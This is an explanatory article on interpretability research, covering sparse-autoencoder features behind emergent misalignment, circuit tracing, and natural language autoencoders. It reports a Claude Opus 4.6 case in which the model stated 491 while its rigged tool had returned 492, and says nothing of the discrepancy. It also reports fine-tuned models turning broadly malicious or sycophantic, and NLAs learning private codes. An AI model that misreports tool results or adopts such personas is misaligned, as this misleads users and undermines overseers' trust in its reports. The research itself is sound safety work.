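This is a first-order estimate, meaning it treats the slope as constant over the whole distance, so it is poor if the slope changes much. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as one possible refinement.

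They compute the score for a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, and subtract. The activations on the prompt are identical in the two cases, because the model reads the prompt before it writes anything. Only the gradients differ. Writing $g_t$ for the bad answer and $g'_t$ for the good one, the difference is

$$\bigl((g'_t - g_t) \cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

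A feature therefore gets a large positive score only if its activation on this prompt differs from its usual level and that difference favours the bad answer over the good one. The gradient alone would also pick out features that could produce the bad answer but were not active.

Suppose fine-tuning has raised feature A to 5 units above its average, and each unit shifts the balance towards the bad answer by 0.01. Feature B is only 0.5 units above its average, but each unit shifts the balance by 0.4. A ranking by activation puts A first. Attribution multiplies the two numbers for each feature, which gives A a score of 0.05 and B a score of 0.20, so it puts B first. Attribution could also find a feature whose activation fine-tuning didn't change, if later layers now respond to it differently. It needs only the misbehaving model, not an earlier version for comparison.

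Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They took the top 100 features from each ranking and steered with all of them. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true when they used 148 pairs of answers for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

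The same feature ranked first in attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, and it is most active on long, emotionally charged political argument. That sounds more like a tone of voice than a character, so "persona" may be too specific a word for what these directions have in common.

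### Would subtracting two averages have been enough?

There is a much cheaper way to get a direction for a trait. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe. To find a direction for "evil", write one set of instructions that asks the model to be evil and another that asks for the opposite. Collect answers to the same questions under both, and let a judge model discard those that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. Then average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers in each group and subtract:

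$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Moskvoretskii and colleagues use 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a plain-language description of the trait is enough to start the process. By comparison, OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens.

Turning a known behaviour on or off doesn't require an SAE, because a simpler method gives the same kind of control. Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, subtracted the average activations on a misaligned model's good answers from those on its bad answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

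The SAE gave researchers ideas about what to look for. A person who subtracts averages has to choose the two groups, and few people would probably have tried sarcasm as an explanation for the effects of insecure code. The features also divide the behaviour into parts. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. A single difference between averages mixes everything that distinguishes the two groups. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) use such a direction in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* and warn that it may also encode differences in content or style.

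The features' descriptions helped identify which ones could cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features whose descriptions sounded relevant, and 25 of them, about one in five, produced coherent misalignment. As a control, they steered three of their models with random features from the same lists of the 200 features that had shifted most. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

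Wang and colleagues say that, in their experience, they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they did not measure the difference, and SAEs have done poorly against simpler methods on several practical tasks. Their case was also easy, as they acknowledge. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could spot it, they had prompts that elicited it, and the two models differed only by a short round of training. Part of the search would have worked with less knowledge. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But someone would have had to recognise them among the 100, and the steering tests still relied on knowing the behaviour. Auditing games are a harder test because the investigators do not know the behaviour.

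### How widely the direction is shared

Most work from 2026 supports the claim that these directions control the behaviour. In the largest model that Vetter and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads in three small models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The same three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13% and from 42% to 11%. The test used only nine prompts, but ten random sets of heads were all less effective in each model.

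The directions also seem to exist before the bad training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints, after 0.22% of its pretraining, and the vector could still steer the finished chat model. Nadaf had an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so that any difference in the activations came from the description. He found a small set of directions shared across several subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout a round of bad fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the unmodified model produced up to 45% misalignment.

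However, the model that Nadaf prevented from using these directions also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have taken away its ability to play any bad character. When he removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about a third.

Researchers disagree about how widely the direction is shared. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted average-difference directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. These results count against the idea of one general direction, since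 broad misalignment was first found in models trained on insecure code. They do not refute the OpenAI result, which concerned individual features in another model, but there too the code model had the most distinctive pattern of active features.

### Why the training spreads

None of these experiments shows why training on a narrow fault has a broad effect. Wang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. In their account, strengthening a malicious speaker makes the model more likely to produce the insecure code or bad advice that fine-tuning rewards, but it also strengthens that character's other traits. But a model could also satisfy the training data by learning only to write insecure code. Steering shows what happens when the direction is active, but it cannot show why training activated that direction rather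 than making a narrower change.

To trace the features back to their origins, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. This suggests that the content contributes to misalignment, but so does the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style, and the experiment does not separate those two.

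Li and colleagues think that the persona explanation is wrong. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They grouped the prompts and report the best layer, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker. Models that were merely instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. These findings help predict where harm will appear, but they don't explain why training on bad advice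 makes nearby answers malicious instead of just wrong.

The intent behind the data is another candidate, because the security-course framing made such a difference in GPT-4o. Nadaf could not reproduce that difference in the answers of his smaller model. Models trained on plain insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. He did find a difference in the expected direction at the first training step, but it was only about 7% of the push towards misaligned answers shared by both datasets.

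The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the rival accounts have not been tested against each other, because each is based on a different combination of models, data and training. They ran 13 datasets on eight models under one procedure and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

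## What circuit tracing showed when Claude ignored a tool's answer

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it tested how the model behaves when a tool returns a wrong result. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to find the answer by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported the result as 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

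The user got the right number but a false account of where it came from. This would matter more if the tool were a test suite or a database and the user needed to know what it had returned. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, automated tests had found a pattern of such replies, and a first look at the model's features found some related to bugs and deception. The investigators wondered whether the model was misreporting results in order to deceive.

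Anthropic investigated this with circuit tracing, which means building a diagram of how features influence one another and the output (an attribution graph) and testing what it suggests. The graph showed two sources for the answer. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result, and an "ends in 91" feature had become active while the model was reading the question, so the model had already worked out its own answer before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, its attention heads brought in information from both places, and the earlier answer had more influence. Anthropic calls this "a more benign explanation".

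### What this says about deception

The graph makes it less likely that the model wrote 491 to deceive, because it shows another way for the number to get into the reply. The timing of the deception features also supports this, since they were active on tokens after the model had written 491. The investigators also let the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model had copied its earlier answer and only afterwards recognised that its report was misleading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about the transcript in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using the graph to check what a natural language autoencoder had suggested.

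The evidence suggests that the model was not deceptive if deception requires a plan made before the false statement, but it somewhat supports calling the model deceptive if letting a statement stand after recognising that it is false is enough. The graph explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it failed to add that the tool had returned 492.

The model may not have mentioned the 492 because its system prompt (instructions it receives before the user's message) described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention this description, and that the prompt also told the model to report results accurately. Running the test again without the statement about hidden outputs would help to settle this, but neither account of the case describes doing so. Nor does either describe suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the answer changes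 to 492, which would be the most direct test of the graph.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The graph in the 491 case used a newer variant, but the original is easier to follow.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can list the features in an activation, but it does not show how a feed-forward block (MLP) turned earlier features into later ones. A *transcoder* is a similar network, but it uses only a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input, rather than to rebuild the activation it receives. It can therefore replace the MLP.

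Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with an SAE, training reduces the prediction error and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

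Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. They also left out tokens it got wrong.

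### Making the copy exact for one prompt

The replacement model agrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure how far each transcoder prediction is from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as an error term. They also record and hold fixed the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, which keep activations in a standard range.

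The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. The match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because even a useless transcoder would match once the error terms added back whatever it missed.

The point of fixing the attention patterns is to make the interactions between features linear. An attention head sets how much to take from each earlier token and then copies information from those tokens. Once the amounts are fixed, copying is just multiplication by constants. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then the source's activation times a weight:

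$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

For the simpler kind of transcoder, whose features write to one layer only, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks the weight into three factors:

$$w_{s\to t} = \bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}\bigr)^{\!\top} J_{s\to t}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

The first is the direction that $s$ writes, the last is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J$ describes how the fixed attention heads and the residual stream carry information from one to the other. The total input to $t$ is the sum of all contributions:

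$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If $h_t$ is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active with strength $h_t$, and otherwise it is off.

These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the most likely next tokens and the error terms. An *error node* has only outgoing edges, because nobody knows what produced the missing part.

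The linear design avoids the problem of equal attribution scores hiding unequal effects, because removing an input from a sum lowers the total by exactly that input's contribution.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a feature for writing "491" receives three inputs in the tool case:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 91", on the question | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
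| "Result of a calculation" | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error node | | | −0.3 |

The total input to the feature for writing "491" is 3.5. A competing feature for writing "492" receives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from "ends in 92", the same 0.8 from "result of a calculation", and 0.2 from an error node, for a total of 2.5. If both features affect the output equally, the model writes 491.

The two "ends in" features are about equally active here, at 6 and 5. Most of the gap comes from the weights, and if both weights were 0.5, the two totals would be equal. Because the weights include the fixed attention patterns, a difference like this could simply mean that the attention heads took more from the question than from the tool's result. The graph would show that this happened but wouldn't explain why.

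The example also gives a testable prediction. Setting "ends in 91" to zero lowers the total for "491" from 3.5 to 0.5. If the threshold is 1, the "491" feature switches off, and the model should write 492. The feature's strength then falls by 3.5, although "ends in 91" contributed only 3.0, so contributions are exact for a feature's input but not always for its strength after the threshold is applied.

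### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, "ends in 91" gets 3.0 out of 4.1, or 73%, "result of a calculation" gets 20%, and the error node 7%. They then multiply the shares along each path. If "ends in 91" takes half of its own input from the digits in the question, those digits account for about 37% of the input to "491" by that route. With $M$ as the table of all shares, the influence over paths of every length is

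$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Nodes with little influence on the output are dropped. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

Next, people read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group those that play the same role. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to different spellings or contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they treated all three as one unit.

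The graph describes the replacement model, so what it suggests about the original model is a hypothesis until someone tests it there. Researchers usually do this by setting a group of features to the negative of its normal value and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it kept the size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirmed that the paths are separate, but not the exact arithmetic.

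These tests hold activations at their altered values across a range of layers, so effects within that range can agree with the graph automatically. The tests are also limited because the researchers keep attention patterns fixed. A change in the model's answer is therefore better evidence than a change in another feature.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented facts about people

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes things up. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. But it said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, when they asked for one.

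The researchers' explanation is that the model declines to answer by default. Features they labelled "can't answer" receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. "Known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers worked this out by comparing how the model responded when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and declined to answer for Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

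In the Karpathy question, several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them heavily, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Apparently, recognising the name was enough to suppress the default of declining, even though the model did not have the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown people. The graphs showed how these features connect to the decision to answer, but left part of the mechanism unexplained. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activations.

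### Why most graphs disappoint

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a subjective figure for one model in early 2025. Even in the successful cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their published examples are the successes, so a reader who sees only those will think the method works better than it does.

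Fixed attention is one of the main causes of failure in circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because it copied the letter from option B. The graph leaves out the important part, which is why the model copied from option B rather than A or C, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

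Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to put it back. A head's attention to an earlier token depends on a score, which combines the activation $h_q$ at the current position with the activation $h_k$ at the earlier one. Writing both activations as sums of features splits the score into pairs:

$$h_q^{\top} W h_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\bigl(v_i^{\top} W v_j\bigr)$$

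Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ is a fixed matrix for the head. Bias and error terms account for the remainder. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on 1945. Interventions that reduced these features on option B and added them to another option supported the explanation.

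To make this improvement, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs, partly because their other options left larger errors. As a result, contributions that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and the edges become gradient estimates that may not hold far from the prompt. The scores also do not directly explain why a head ignored some other token, because tokens compete for a head's attention.

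The 491 graph belongs to this newer family. It was built with weakly causal crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but cover several layers at once. The method could in principle show why the model's attention heads took more from its own calculation than from the tool's result, which is the central question in this case. The published accounts report that the heads did this, but not which pairs of features were responsible.

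Tracing can also fail because the transcoder doesn't fully reconstruct the model's activations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the error can be much higher on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for a password-stealing macro with the letters scrambled. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious problem for investigating unexpected behaviour, which strange prompts often cause. It also weakens the argument from timing in the 491 case. The absence of deception features before the answer is weak evidence if the dictionary has no feature for the relevant kind of deception. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation.

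A graph also leaves out every inactive feature, even though a feature's inactivity can explain the behaviour. The Karpathy error happened because the "can't answer" features were not active enough, which the researchers could see only because they had compared prompts where those features were on and off. Ameisen and colleagues have no general way to find the important inactive features among tens of millions. In the tool case, the model may well have a feature for pointing out a discrepancy, and something may have suppressed it. A graph of the active features behind "491" would not show this, but an investigator could look for such a feature by finding a similar prompt on which the model does mention the conflict.

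Each graph covers one output on one prompt. Anthropic found a pattern of misreported results but published a graph for only one of them, and other cases may have other causes. The researchers can also compute prompt-independent weights between features, but many of these weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Comparing many graphs is difficult too, because features tend to be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The model may therefore be doing the same thing on two prompts even if their graphs have no features in common.

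The work also takes time, because a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism within ten minutes but usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture, and more time to test it. Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. They discovered that it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 only when they plotted its activity over all two-digit sums. Researchers cannot check features for deception this completely.

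Finally, the replacement can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original model's. Training rewards a transcoder for predicting MLP outputs, which many different mechanisms could do. When Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders that cover one layer each, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version compressed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the back-and-forth disappeared. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is misleading if the original model does use that back-and-forth.

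To measure how well the graph describes the original model, the researchers removed features from that model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to test. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of steps in the graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

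### What open tools and newer work have changed

At first, only Anthropic could make these graphs for its models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making them on models with public weights, and a website hosted by Neuronpedia where people can explore them. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes, but it needs transcoders that somebody has already trained. Jin and Harrasse's *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* presents CLT-Forge, a library that trains cross-layer transcoders. On eight GPUs, it can handle 1.5 million features for a version of Llama with a billion weights. A university group could therefore use the method, though at a much smaller scale than Anthropic's 30 million features. Outsiders still cannot check the 491 graph, because the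 weights of Claude Opus 4.6 are not public.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the graphs to a model that takes images as well as text, although human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only how training a model to reason changed its computation. These graphs are smaller but don't fully explain the answer, which is a sensible trade when the surprising behaviour appeared after a known round of training.

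It has become less clear that transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons on measures of graph quality. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively neurons. At practical levels of sparsity, one family of transcoders left less of the graph unexplained than neurons did, but another family did not. Graphs built from neurons also identified features related to distress and apology in Gemma 3 27B. If neurons are good enough, researchers can avoid the expensive training of transcoders and the error nodes that come with them, though they still have to interpret units that may each respond to several things.

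The largest practical change may be that annotating graphs takes less human labour. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then group the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, another language model matched the automatic groups to the right texts about as well as it matched the human groups.

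They then tried 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The automatic method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. The right answer became less likely when that group was suppressed and more likely when it was amplified. This was a favourable test, because researchers already knew what the graphs should contain.

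Low costs also let researchers search for surprises instead of waiting for them. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model choose ten for people to examine. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The model seems to have represented the river before naming it.

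All these experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than Claude Opus 4.6. The automatic method also uses only descriptions of the features, not where in the prompt they are active or how they connect. On arithmetic prompts, its groups were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about, so a person would probably still need to go through the graph in a case like 491.

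## How reading activations as text explained replies in the wrong language

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic also found that early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. For example, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message from someone who was drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room.

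Investigators usually start with only a vague idea of what caused unexpected behaviour, so a tool that doesn't need a precise question is useful. For the replies in the wrong language, they used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns one activation into text. Anthropic's system card calls the tool an "activation oracle", but researchers normally use that name for a model that answers questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described the tool as an NLA and reported what they thought had caused the problem.

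### From "Russian" to the training data

The NLA's text mentioned Russian for tokens that come before "vodka", the obvious cue for Russian in the prompt. For the token "next" (in "the next room"), it included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". For "sitting", it described the prompt as "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A language model's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "vodka" could not have influenced either description.

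A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supported this reading. Its feature for Russia, which makes words like "Moscow" more likely, also became active on "next". This agreement matters because the part of the NLA that writes the text is itself a language model, made from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. If that snapshot already tended to guess people's native languages, it might have added the guess when describing an activation that contained nothing about Russian. An SAE feature is a much simpler calculation, so it is less able to add information that isn't in the activation.

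Next, the investigators replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. This showed that the Russian reply did not depend on the word "vodka". The experiment did not identify what the model was responding to instead, and neither do the published accounts.

The investigators also ran the NLA on every token of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, then searched the NLA's output for the names of languages. In each transcript, the output mentioned the language of the reply long before the model started using it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool wasn't naming languages at random. The accounts don't include a count of these mentions for English prompts that the model answered in English, so it is unclear how reliably an early mention of Russian predicts a Russian reply.

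The model seemed so fixed on the user's native language that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on these pairs could only work out which language to reply in from traces of the original language in the English prompt, so the training would teach it to guess where the user comes from. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

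The main evidence for this explanation came from finding the faulty training data. The NLA's text did not mention training data, and the researchers had described the fault before they found it, so the match is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the data the cause, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that it corroborated their hypothesis. The more cautious wording is better supported, because neither account reports retraining the model without the faulty examples to see whether the problem went away.

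It is also hard to tell how much the NLA contributed. A developer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have searched the training data for mismatched languages without an interpretability tool. The NLA did point to a more specific fault, that the English prompts were translations.

### How an NLA works

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's usual numbers, and writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* produces an estimate of the activation from this text alone. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear adjustment.

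Training makes the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\bigl[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $AV$ writes about it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols mean an average over many activations and over the texts that the verbaliser might write. Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

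$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the NLA does no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Plain copies of the model are a poor starting point, because the model has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and produces nonsense in response. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that are cut off partway and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the cutoff. The verbaliser learns to produce this description from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

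In the second stage, the two copies train together. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. It receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, and becomes more likely to write the kind of description that scored well. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the supervised stage. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

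This takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The finished NLA generates around 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one over every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why the training does not require true explanations

The loss compares two activations and does not measure whether the text is true, so any sentence that helps the reconstructor improves the score. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the NLA's text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning.

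Private codes did appear in a toy setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on texts generated from a template, so he knew every fact in them. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser used some false wording that its reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording, although it still responded to the true claims.

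Descriptions in ordinary English can also score well without being true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, told Claude to write false descriptions for the supervised stage of training an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible. An NLA trained normally reached 0.70.

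Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it was supposed to make everything up. The reconstructor seems to rely heavily on the final paragraph, which describes that word, and an NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached 0.67. Zhang and Turner suggest that the false claims may also have been related to the passage in a consistent way that the reconstructor could learn.

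In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every training description. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is always the same doesn't help the reconstructor, and the text has a length limit, so the verbaliser does better by using the space for something else. The training seems good at removing useless text, which is different from removing false text.

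Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose an NLA wrote "the English looks translated from Russian, and the model is planning to reply in Russian". If the first half were enough to rebuild the activation, removing the second half would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing the second half with a false account of the model's plans would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

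### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can get better evidence by using the NLA's text to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

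$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used the layer that earlier work had linked to the planning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may therefore have been reading a layer that matters less for the rhyme.

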